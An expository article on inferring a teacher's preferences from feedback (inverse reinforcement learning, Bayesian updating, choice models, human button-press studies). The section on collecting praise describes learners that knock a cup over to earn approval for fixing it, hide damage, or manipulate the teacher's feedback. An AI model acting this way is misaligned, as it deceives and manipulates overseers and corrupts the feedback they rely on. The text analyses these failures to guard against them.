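# Inferring a teacher's preferences from feedback when learner and teacher share a state space

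## What the learner must find out and what it shares with the teacher

Inferring preferences from feedback is a problem in machine learning and decision theory. One agent, the learner, must do what another agent, the teacher, wants without being told what that is. The learner sees only the teacher's feedback, which may be a rating of its work, a press of a button marked good or bad, a choice of the better of two outcomes, or a demonstration of the task. From this it must work out which situations the teacher prefers, and by how much, and act accordingly. The teacher is usually a person and the learner a robot or a program, but the mathematics depends little on that.

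The usual alternative is for a designer to write the goals down by hand, which is harder than it looks. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but that ignores its distance from the cars ahead and behind, and the designer must tune each addition against the others. Learning from an expert avoids some of this labour. In a well-known application they describe, engineers inferred a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded behaviour, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

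Statisticians studied an older version of the problem, called preference elicitation. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it as finding out whether a decision maker prefers some events to others, and by how much, assuming the decision maker picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. In applications such as modelling customers, the choices are static. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the question for an agent that acts over time in an environment. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour instead of finding good behaviour for given rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it and found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, which is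 still a difficulty in the field. They used heuristics to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded instead that the learner needs a probability for each reward function. Their opening example is a world of four states in which at least three quite different reward functions explain what the expert does. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later generalised this Bayesian approach by restating inverse reinforcement learning as a case of preference elicitation.

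### A cup, a table and a sink

A robot stands by a table with a cup in its hand. A sink is one step away. The robot can put the cup down where it is, or carry it to the sink and lower it in. The table is cluttered, so a cup that the robot puts down there stays with probability 0.9 and falls to the floor with probability 0.1. Carrying the cup and lowering it into the sink always work. (The numbers here are for illustration only.)

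A state describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment. This small world has five states: the robot holds the cup by the table, the robot holds the cup by the sink, the cup is on the table (T), in the sink (S) or on the floor (F). Putting down, carrying and lowering are actions. The figures 0.9 and 0.1 are transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each available action. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the teacher wants it. Some researchers let the number depend on the action as well. Ramachandran and Amir use states alone to avoid overfitting, since a problem of this kind typically offers limited information about the value of actions.

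Rewards can arrive sooner or later, so the model also needs an exchange rate between them. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, does this job. If the learner passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the total is

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

A Markov decision process, the most common model in this literature, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

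Suppose the teacher is equally happy with the cup on the table or in the sink but does not want it on the floor, so T and S have reward 1 and F has reward 0. Holding the cup also has reward 0, and the episode ends once the cup comes to rest. Putting the cup down then has an expected total of $0.9\gamma$, since the reward comes one step later and only nine times in ten. Walking to the sink has a total of $\gamma^2$, since the reward is certain but comes two steps later. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the totals are 0.855 and 0.9025, so the robot should walk to the sink. With $\gamma = 0.8$ they are 0.72 and 0.64, so it should use the table. Each total is a Q-value, the total reward to expect from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting as well as possible afterwards. A best policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state.

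Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument for learning the reward function rather than copying the teacher's policy: even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward function carries over. In the cup example, if $\gamma$ stays at 0.95 but somebody clears the table so that putting the cup down always works, the table is now worth 0.95 and the sink still 0.9025. A learner that had copied the teacher's policy would still walk to the sink, while one that knew the rewards would recalculate and put the cup on the table.

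### Sharing states

All of this assumes that the teacher's preferences are a function on the robot's five states. This substantial assumption has three parts that can fail separately: the teacher and learner use the same set of states, they agree on which state has occurred, and they predict the same consequences of actions.

When the learner and teacher share a set of states, the learner knows what form the teacher's reward function takes, even if it knows little else about the teacher. Ramachandran and Amir number the states $s_1$ to $s_N$ and treat the reward function as a list of $N$ numbers, one for each state. The robot would lose this knowledge if the teacher cared whether the cup was cracked. The model's five states don't distinguish a cracked cup from an intact one, so no list of five numbers can express that preference, and more feedback would not help. Taylor's problem of two ontologies,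 in which the teacher and learner divide the world up differently, arises in cases like this.

When the learner and teacher agree on which state has occurred, the learner can credit feedback to the right entry in the list. If the teacher sees the cup in the sink and says "good", but the learner's camera places the cup on the table, the learner rates the wrong state more highly. Demonstrations also suffer, though less obviously, when the two see different things. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) deals with an expert who can see the full state while the learner cannot. Such an expert never shows the learner how to gather information, because the expert doesn't need to gather any. A teacher who already knows that the sink is full of dishes walks straight to the table, and a robot that imitates this in another kitchen never learns to look in the sink first.

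The agreement about consequences matters for two reasons. First, the learner needs the transition probabilities to plan, because it uses them to turn a list of rewards into Q-values, as in the sums above. Second, the learner can infer what the teacher wants from an action only if it takes into account what the teacher expected to happen. Suppose the table tilts slightly, and the learner has noticed but the teacher hasn't. The teacher puts the cup down and it slides off. A learner that assumes the teacher knew about the tilt will take this as a sign that the teacher likes cups on the floor.

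Most papers include these conditions in the problem statement. In Russell's definition, as Ramachandran and Amir quote it, the learner infers the reward from measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, together with a model of the environment. The learner can tell from the sensory inputs which state the agent took itself to be in, and from the model what the agent's actions would lead to. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis likewise treat the agent's preferences as unknown and the environment's dynamics as known, though they add that the second assumption can be relaxed by putting probabilities on the dynamics too. Arora and Doshi list fully observable states and fully known transition probabilities among the inputs of the classical method. These assumptions are idealisations for a robot in a real kitchen, but they isolate the question of how much a learner can find out from feedback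 when it is missing only the teacher's preferences.

### Doing what the teacher wants and collecting praise

Inferring a teacher's preferences is a different task from getting as many approvals and as few disapprovals as possible, even if the teacher gives feedback only by pressing an approval or a disapproval button. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) explains why. One of its examples is a learner that secretly makes a mess so that it can earn good evaluations for cleaning it up.

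In the cup example, the teacher wants the cup on the table, where it already stands, and leaves the room. The robot tips it onto the floor, waits for the teacher to come back, and picks it up in full view. The teacher presses the approval button. Ten rounds of this produce ten approvals, while a robot that leaves the cup alone gets none. By the teacher's reward function, the ten rounds are worse than doing nothing, because the cup spent part of the time on the floor. The robot that counts approvals has made no mistake by its own standard, because its goal is different from the teacher's.

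A learner can gain extra reward by causing damage and then repairing it, even if it hides nothing from the teacher. Cederborg reviews experiments in which an agent moved to a bad location and then returned to where it had started through a series of good actions. Human teachers tended to give more positive than negative feedback over the whole loop. Feedback is safe to add up only if it is potential-based, which means that the feedback for each step equals the value of the new state minus the value of the old one (leaving discounting aside), so any round trip sums to zero. If a teacher gives −1 for knocking a cup down and +2 for putting it back, the learner gains 1 from every round trip. Cederborg concludes that there is little reason to expect potential-based feedback from people, even from those who care only about the end state.

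He gives other cases. If a teacher gives more praise than blame and stops once the learner has mastered the task, a learner that counts button presses gets more reward by learning slowly. If the teacher mostly finds fault, that learner does better by being so unpleasant that the teacher leaves. A learner that wants to know what the teacher wants has no reason to drive this teacher away, because every complaint helps it learn what not to do. A learner that counts button presses can also avoid a bad mark by hiding a broken cup. But Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners trying to figure out...*, point out that a learner trying to find out what the teacher wants might draw the teacher's attention to possible damage, because the evaluation will then be more accurate even if it is lower.

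Cederborg suggests that designers imagine the system finding one of these tricks and ask whether they would count it as a success. A designer who would be pleased wanted a system that collects good evaluations, while one who would be dismayed wanted something else and has made a wrong assumption about what the button presses mean. Cederborg and Oudeyer hold that counting approvals is the right policy for a teacher who is fully informed, judges absolute performance and never stops evaluating. Taking the short cut therefore means guessing that the teacher fits this description, which is a poor guess given the evidence from human teachers.

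A learner that infers a reward function instead of counting approvals can still have an incentive to cheat. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a paper on agents that keep learning with a person in the loop, raises the worry that such an agent could manipulate the person and thereby the learning process. If the learner is scored by the reward function it will have learned after further feedback, it gains by steering the teacher towards feedback that is easy to satisfy. The solution is for the learner to treat the teacher's reward function as a fact that was fixed before any feedback was given. Praise that the learner has engineered then doesn't change what the teacher wants, and a learner that knows how the praise came about should regard it as weak evidence.

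### The eight candidates

If the reward function is fixed but unknown, the learner can assign a probability to each candidate reward function. Its probabilities before the feedback are the prior. The teacher model gives the probability of the actual feedback under each candidate, which is called that candidate's likelihood. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior, the learner's probabilities after the feedback, and they serve as the prior for the next piece of feedback.

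For the cup, let each of the three end states be worth either 0 or 1 to the teacher. Writing the rewards in the order T, S, F, there are eight candidates:

(0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,1,1).

The learner starts with probability 1/8 on each of the eight candidates. Each end state has reward 1 in four of them, so the learner gives even odds that the teacher wants the cup in the sink, and the same for the table and the floor. Under this prior, learning the reward of one end state would not change the learner's beliefs about the other two. The first and last candidates describe a teacher who does not mind where the cup ends up. Allowing only two reward values keeps the list to eight candidates, but two values cannot represent a teacher who likes the table best, the sink less and the floor least.

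The learner can already plan with these probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner with probabilities over reward functions loses least, on average, if it computes the mean reward of each state and follows the best policy for those means. This is because, for a fixed policy, the expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards whose weights depend only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.95$, putting the cup down on the cluttered table gives T a weight of 0.855 and F a weight of 0.095, whatever the teacher wants. Averaging the totals over the eight candidates therefore gives the same number as using the average rewards.

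Before any feedback, each end state has a mean reward of 0.5. Putting the cup on the table scores 0.475 and taking it to the sink scores about 0.451, so the robot chooses the table only because it is nearer. If the robot could also drop the cup straight onto the floor, that action would score 0.475 too.

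## How a piece of feedback depends on what the teacher wants

The learner needs a teacher model to revise its probabilities for the eight candidates. This model, $P(f \mid R)$, gives the probability of a piece of feedback $f$ if the teacher's reward function is $R$.

Many learning algorithms don't explicitly include a function that relates feedback to what the teacher wants. Cederborg argues that they still depend on one, because any algorithm that learns from a teacher amounts to an interpretation of the teacher's behaviour. A program that copies the teacher's movements does what the teacher wants only if the teacher wants it to make those movements. A program that adds up approvals relies on a different assumption, about what the teacher means by approving. Designers can compare the accuracy of such interpretations because they know what the system is for. Like a robot's map of a forest,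 no interpretation that fits into a computer will be fully accurate, but some are more accurate than others.

In Cederborg's example, a teacher eats candy in front of the television. The teacher may not want the learner to do the same, and may not like the tooth damage that predictably follows. Suppose the learner assumes that the teacher has a clear goal and pursues it by the best means, apart from some random error. Because the behaviour reliably damages teeth, the learner may conclude that tooth damage is the goal and look for a quicker way to cause it. With more observations, the learner could work out exactly which situations call for candy, or which sort of tooth damage the teacher supposedly prefers, and still be wrong. The mistake is in $P(f \mid R)$, and Bayes' rule cannot correct it unless the learner gives some probability to other teacher models.

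### Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

Suppose the teacher rates a state $s$ with a number $y$. The simplest model takes the rating to be the reward plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$p(y \mid R) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y - R(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the teacher gives the cup on the table a score of 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, this density is about 3.3 times as high for the candidates with $R(T)=1$ as for those with $R(T)=0$. The model assumes that the teacher's scale has the same zero and units as the reward function. This assumption fails for a teacher who never gives full marks. The model also assumes that scores are too high as often as they are too low, and that the errors are equally large for good and bad states.

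A comparison needs no scale, because the teacher only has to name the better of two things, $A$ and $B$. These can be states or whole courses of events, in which case $R(A)$ is the total reward along the way. The Bradley-Terry model, also called the logistic model, gives

$$P(A \succ B \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the teacher picks $A$, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the teacher picks the option with the higher reward. The probit model follows from the rating model. If the teacher silently rates both options with independent normal noise and names the one with the higher rating, the difference between the two errors is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and so

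$$P(A \succ B \mid R) = \Phi\left(\frac{R(A) - R(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The two curves are hard to tell apart when the options are close in reward, but they assign very different probabilities to surprising answers. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma$ is chosen so that both curves have the same slope at zero. If one option is better by 6, the teacher names the worse one about one time in 400 under the logistic model and about one time in 12,000 under the probit model. A single accidental wrong answer to an obvious question therefore shifts a probit learner's beliefs much further than a logistic learner's.

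Both models make the teacher's consistency depend only on the difference in reward, so they cannot represent a difference that is trivial but easy to see. A teacher who cares very slightly which way the cup's handle points, and always notices, will give the same answer every time, and the learner will mistake this for a strong preference.

For demonstrations, the usual model makes the probability of each action proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_R(s,a))$, where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ under the reward function $R$. The likelihood of a demonstration $\xi$ multiplies these probabilities over its steps:

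$$P(\xi \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi} \frac{\exp(\beta Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta Q_R(s,b))}$$

The sum runs over all the actions $b$ available in that state.

Suppose the teacher is holding a cup by the cluttered table and carries the cup to the sink, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\beta = 10$. Under (1,1,0), the Q-values are 0.855 for the table and 0.9025 for the sink, as before, so the teacher chooses the sink with probability 0.62. Under (0,1,0), where only the sink has value, the Q-values are 0 and 0.9025, and the probability is above 0.999. (Once at the sink, the teacher can only lower the cup, so that step doesn't change either probability.) The demonstration therefore favours (0,1,0) over (1,1,0), but only by a factor of 1.6, because a teacher who values the table and sink equally also has a reason to avoid the clutter.

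Under this model, the teacher must know the transition probabilities, discount future rewards as the learner assumes, and make worse mistakes less often. The learner must solve a planning problem for each candidate set of preferences before it can compute a likelihood.

### Feedback as a choice among options

The Bradley-Terry formula and the demonstration formula have the same shape: the exponentiated value of what the teacher did, divided by the sum of the same quantity over everything the teacher could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this shape to many other kinds of feedback. Their model has a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ from which the teacher chooses, a map $\psi$ that turns each option into a course of events or a probability distribution over courses of events, and a choice probability:

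$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[R(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[R(\xi)]\right)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sequences of events that an option may lead to. The map, called grounding, is needed because a reward function assigns values only to what happens in the world, not to a sentence or a button press.

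| Feedback | The teacher's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | either of the two things on show | itself |
| Demonstration | any course of events the teacher could have shown | itself |
| Correction by hand | any push on the robot's arm, or none | the planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Off switch | pressing it, or doing nothing | the robot stays where it stopped, or it finishes its plan |
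| Good or bad press | good, or bad | what the robot did, or what the teacher expected it to do |
| Instruction in words | any instruction within the task | a random pick among the courses of events that fit the words |
| State of the house on the robot's arrival | any state the house could have been in | a random pick among the histories that end in that state |

In their version of a demonstration, the teacher chooses a whole course of events at once. They also mention a variant in which the teacher chooses one action at a time and Q-values replace total rewards, which gives the step-by-step formula above.

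Treating feedback as a choice is useful mainly because the learner can also learn from what the teacher did not do. Someone who switches the robot off could have let it carry on, so the learner can infer that the robot's plan had a lower reward than standing still. Similarly, a robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a teacher who wanted it to stand still would have told it to do that instead. The sum in the denominator accounts for such alternatives.

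In the comparison, the learner shows the teacher a picture of the cup on the table and one of the cup in the sink, and the teacher picks the sink. The options are the two pictures, each standing for the state it shows, and we set $\beta = 2$. Under (0,1,0) and (0,1,1), the sink is better by 1, so the teacher picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. Under (1,0,0) and (1,0,1), the table is better by 1, and the probability is 0.12. Under the other four candidates, the teacher is indifferent, and it is 0.5. With equal priors, the probability that the teacher wants the cup in the sink rises from 0.5 to 0.69. The probability for the floor stays at 0.5 because the comparison didn't involve the floor.

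Now the correction. The robot starts to put the cup down on the cluttered table, and the teacher pushes its arm over to the sink. The teacher could also have left the robot alone, which stands for the cup on the table with probability 0.9 and on the floor with probability 0.1. Whether there was anything else the teacher could have done is for the designer to decide. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat a correction as a choice between the corrected path and the robot's own. Jeon and colleagues call that an improvement, and for a correction they count every push the teacher might have given. In the kitchen, the extra option could be a push past the edge of the table, which would drop the cup on the floor. Leaving discounting aside and keeping $\beta = 2$, the push towards the sink has these probabilities:

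| Candidate (T, S, F) | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| (1,1,0) | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| (0,1,1) | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.14 | 0.12 |

With two options, the learner can hardly tell (0,1,0) from (0,1,1). With three, it favours (0,1,0) by a factor of 1.7, because a teacher who was happy with the cup on the floor might just as well have pushed it there. But if the teacher never thought of pushing the cup off the table, that inference has no basis. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody lists the options for the teacher, the learner has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong reward function.

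### What the rationality parameter does

When $\beta$ is 0, every exponential equals one, so the teacher picks each option with the same probability whatever the reward function. All candidate reward functions then have the same likelihood, and the learner learns nothing from any amount of feedback. As $\beta$ grows without bound, the probability of choosing anything but a best option shrinks to zero. In this limit, each piece of feedback requires the reward function to value the chosen option at least as much as every other option. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison divides the space of possible weights with a hyperplane, and the learner discards the weights on one side.

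Hard constraints are convenient to compute with, but they don't allow for the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher prefers the sink to the table, says so on Monday, and presses the wrong key on Tuesday. With unbounded $\beta$, Monday's answer rules out every candidate that ranks the table higher, and Tuesday's rules out every candidate that ranks the sink higher, including the true one. The learner becomes certain that the teacher has no preference. With $\beta = 2$, the learner seems to respond much more sensibly to the contradiction. It returns to even odds between a teacher who prefers the sink and one who prefers the table, and its probability that the teacher has no preference rises only from 0.5 to 0.70.

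Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by treating people as satisficers, the economist Herbert Simon's term for those who settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that the teacher's choices fall short of the best option by $\varepsilon$ on average. Many sets of choice probabilities fit that description. The one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing more about the teacher, is given by the exponential formula, with exactly one value of $\beta$ for each $\varepsilon$. For two options that differ by 1, the relation is $\varepsilon = 1/(1+e^{\beta})$. A $\beta$ of 2 corresponds to an average loss of 0.12, and a $\beta$ of 0 to a loss of 0.5, the same as choosing by coin toss. A larger loss requires a negative $\beta$, which describes a teacher who tends to choose the worse option.

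The derivation justifies the formula as a way of assuming little, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. A value of $\beta$ is meaningful only once the units of reward are fixed, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### What "good" refers to

A press of an approval button may be the hardest kind of feedback to write a formula for, even though it is the simplest to record. Suppose the teacher likes the cup best in the sink, less on the table and least on the floor, and the robot moves it from the floor to the table. The teacher might press "good" because the table is better than the floor, or "bad" because the sink would have been better still.

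If the press refers to the state reached, the answer depends on whether the table meets the teacher's standard. If it refers to the action chosen, the press should be "bad", because the robot could have taken the cup to the sink. If it refers to improvement, the press should be "good", because the table is better than the floor. For a robot that goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and with $\Lambda(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, one can write the three readings as

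$$\text{state:} \quad P(\text{good} \mid R) = \Lambda\left(\beta\,(R(s') - k)\right)$$

$$\text{action:} \quad P(\text{good} \mid R) = \begin{cases} 1-\delta & \text{if } a \text{ is a best action in } s \text{ under } R \\ \delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{improvement:} \quad P(\text{good} \mid R) = \Lambda\left(\beta\,(R(s') - R(s))\right)$$

where $k$ is the teacher's standard and $\delta$ is the chance of pressing the wrong button. A learner that uses the state reading on a teacher who rewards improvement will come to think the table is a fine place for the cup.

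Cederborg illustrates other possible readings with a listener who marks down a song in a music app. The song may be the wrong genre for the occasion, worse than the one the listener expected next, worse than the one they would have picked, or too abrupt a change of mood. Policy Shaping, an algorithm that learns from approval and disapproval, treats feedback as a judgment of the action, and Cederborg reports that it works well with human teachers.

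Jeon and colleagues use expectations instead, citing experiments in which people judged a robot relative to how well they had expected it to do. In their formula "good" stands for what the robot did and "bad" for what the teacher expected:

$$P(\text{good} \mid R) = \Lambda\left(\beta\,(R(\xi_{\text{robot}}) - R(\xi_{\text{expected}}))\right)$$

If the robot does exactly what the teacher expected, the difference is zero and the probability of "good" is one half under every reward function. Once the robot has learned the task and the teacher knows this, the teacher would therefore praise or blame it at random, and the robot would learn nothing from the feedback.

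### How people use the buttons

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports the round-trip experiments that Cederborg's survey describes. The experiments tested whether people give rewards as if the learner will try to collect as many as possible, or as comments on what it has just done. Participants trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, following the left and top edges and staying out of a garden that filled the other four tiles. After each step, the participant gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (scored −1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (scored +1).

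In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 steps, each by a different dog, covering every possible move on the grid. The researchers added up each person's scores along a loop: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left, back to the start. The average total was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people had a positive total. A dog that wanted as much reward as possible would have kept walking this loop and never entered the house. The participants didn't assume that dogs were indifferent to praise and scolding. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a later and longer report by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, notes that 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all.

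Under a strict form of the improvement reading, the feedback would be potential-based and would sum to zero around the loop, so a positive total also counts against that form.

The choice between actions and states is less clear. When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by their pattern of scores, they found two clusters of 17 people and a mixed group of five others. One cluster rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other judged the tile the dog arrived on, and rewarded it for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Most of the people in this second cluster had understood the task, since only five of the 17 failed to mention going to the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn. The later report used a different measure of similarity between participants and found clusters of 15 and 16, with eight people left over, so the even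 split doesn't depend on one way of grouping. Only one participant in the original analysis gave feedback suited to a dog that maximises reward.

Ho and colleagues tested 80 new participants to check whether mixing physical and verbal feedback on one slider could have confounded the result, since people might read shocks and treats as incentives but scolding and praise as comments. Half used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half a purely verbal one. Scores contained at least one profitable loop for 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

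People don't usually teach by judging isolated steps by 24 different dogs, though, and a teacher might stop praising each step once a dog knows the way. So the researchers also had 37 people train a single dog over eight days. The dog followed a fixed script in which it improved, walked perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The average total fell to +0.67, and the total was positive for 24 of the 37 people. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog walked perfectly for seven days before the loop, and the average total was +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

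This last result weakens the case somewhat. Given enough time, people do cut back on praise, and that particular loop stops yielding a net reward. Ho and colleagues reply that praise for the correct steps along the way was still clearly above zero on that day, so other loops may still have yielded one, and that a teacher who wanted to remove the incentive could have done so much sooner. The same finding also fits poorly with the formula based on expectations. After watching seven perfect days, these participants still praised more of the same behavior, whereas the formula predicts that they would choose between praise and blame at random.

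All of this evidence comes from online participants training imaginary dogs on a nine-tile grid, and people training a real household robot may behave differently. But the evidence against treating presses as a quantity to add up is strong. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, find something similar in how people understand punishment. People treat it as a signal to interpret, and expect a harmless punishment that conveys the message to work as well as a harmful one.

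A learner that treats feedback as a signal can use Bayes' rule on it. Ho and colleagues model such a learner with probabilities over the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher is trying to teach:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

where $h$ is the history of states, actions and feedback. To infer a reward function instead, one can put a best policy for $R$ in the place of $\pi^*$, which leads back to the action reading.

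No single formula will fit both large clusters, so a learner that meets a new teacher should leave open whether the presses refer to actions or to states, and what silence means. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback, including the absence of feedback, as discrete signals whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. If a teacher praises nine correct actions in ten and never punishes, silence has probability 0.1 after a correct action and 1 after a wrong one, so silence multiplies the odds of a mistake by ten. If a teacher punishes nine mistakes in ten and never praises, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was correct.

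### Combining different kinds of feedback

A learner that has a likelihood for each kind of feedback can put them together without converting one kind into another. If the pieces $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are independent once the reward function is given, their joint likelihood is the product

$$P(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(f_i \mid R)$$

The factors can have different forms. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies likelihoods for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, then approximates the posterior with neural networks. Each factor can also have its own $\beta$, because someone who makes comparisons carefully may control a robot arm poorly.

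For the cup, the learner multiplies the likelihood of the comparison by that of the correction with three options. This gives 0.69 for (0,1,0), 0.41 for (0,1,1), 0.26 for (1,1,0) and 0.015 for (1,0,0). Once it has done the same for the other four candidates and divided by the sum, the probability that the teacher wants the cup in the sink is 0.86, up from 0.69 after the comparison alone. The probability that the teacher would be happy with the floor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.36, almost entirely because of the push that the teacher didn't give. (With only two options for the correction it would have dropped to 0.49.)

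Jeon and colleagues work through a larger case, in the limit of unbounded $\beta$. A robot arm has to balance efficient movement against its distances from a person and a table, and the learner starts with 1,371 possible weightings of the three. First, a designer writes a reward function that works in two training settings. This rules out many weightings, but some of the remaining ones bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two new settings. The teacher then improves one of the robot's paths and finally answers one comparison. Every weighting consistent with all three pieces of feedback produces the same movement in all four settings.

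Jeon and colleagues point out that when several kinds of feedback are available, the teacher's choice among them is informative too. Someone who hits the off switch has decided against correcting the arm by hand, which suggests that stopping it was the better remedy. They call this choice a meta-choice and model it with the same exponential formula, with the kinds of feedback as the options.

The simple product is accurate only to the extent that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function $R$. In general, each factor should be $P(f_i \mid f_1, \dots, f_{i-1}, R)$, which also conditions on the earlier feedback. The dog trainers who gave less praise as the days went by broke the independence assumption, since the same correct step earned a different score on day three and on day eight. A learner that ignored the history could mistake the decline for a change of mind about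 the path. Errors that affect many pieces of feedback do more damage. If the teacher wrongly believes that the sink is full and says ten times that the cup belongs on the table, the learner multiplies ten factors and ends up nearly certain, even though all ten come from the same mistake.

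## Exact answers for finitely many reward functions and for simple ratings

Cederborg and Oudeyer state the learner's problem in a form that covers any kind of feedback, including facial expressions and recordings of brain activity. In their simplest version, the teacher has a utility function $u^*$, which gives a number to every action in every state. This number already includes all the later consequences of the action, so $u^*$ is closer to a table of Q-values than to a reward function on states. The learner knows the teacher model and has a prior over utility functions. It gets a fixed record of states, actions and feedback, and has to return a policy $\pi$. Its success is

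$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[u^*(s, \pi(s))\right],$$

the average utility, over randomly drawn states, of the actions that the policy picks.

They then bring the problem closer to real life in seven setups:

| Setup | What the learner has to deal with |
|---|---|
| 1 | It and the teacher both see the whole state, and it knows the teacher model |
| 2 | It knows only how probable each possible teacher model is |
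| 3 | It can choose actions that will bring informative feedback |
| 4 | The teacher sees only part of the state and reacts to what they believe it is |
| 5 | The learner also sees only part of the state, through its sensors |
| 6 | It no longer knows how probable the teacher models are |
| 7 | The teacher is a real person, with no utility function in their head |

In setup 4, the teacher no longer sees everything, but the teacher and learner still share a set of states. A teacher who hasn't looked under the rug may falsely believe that the dust is gone, but the state the teacher believes in is still one of those in the learner's model. Cederborg and Oudeyer hold that the problem still has an "analytical optimal solution" for any finite record of feedback, provided that the learner knows all the prior probabilities, including those for how the teacher forms beliefs. That is, one can write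 down the sums and integrals that define the best policy, though they warn that evaluating these may be intractable even in setup 1.

Nobody can compute the learner's score when the teacher is a real person, so Cederborg and Oudeyer replace $u^*$ with the teacher's informed preferences, roughly what the teacher would want if they knew and understood everything they would consider relevant. In one example, Steve owns an expensive robot guard and hopes to film his enemy Bill breaking in. A masked burglar much taller than Bill turns up, and Steve orders the hiding robot to move forward and get a picture of Bill's face. If Steve would want the robot to stay hidden once he knew that this wasn't Bill, then the robot succeeds by disobeying. But if Steve will never find out who it was unless the robot moves, he may badly need the picture, even though an informed Steve would have no use for it. The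 criterion is therefore what the informed teacher would consider best for the uninformed one.

### Multiply, sum, divide, repeat

In setup 1, if the list of candidates is short, the learner can apply Bayes' rule by hand, once for each piece of feedback. If the candidates $R_1, \dots, R_N$ have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then feedback $f$ changes them to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, P(f \mid R_i)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j\, P(f \mid R_j).$$

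The normalising constant $Z$ is also the probability the learner assigned to this feedback before receiving it. Each candidate's probability is therefore multiplied by $P(f \mid R_i)/Z$, which Cederborg and Oudeyer describe as a measure of how well the candidate predicted the feedback compared with the other plausible ones.

Suppose the learner starts again with equal probabilities for the eight cup candidates and asks whether the teacher prefers the cup on the table or on the floor. The teacher says the table, and gives the same answer when asked again. With $\beta = 2$, the calculation goes as follows:

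| Candidates (T, S, F) | T compared with F | Prior | Likelihood | After one answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0), (1,1,0) | better | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,1) | equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| (0,0,1), (0,1,1) | worse | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

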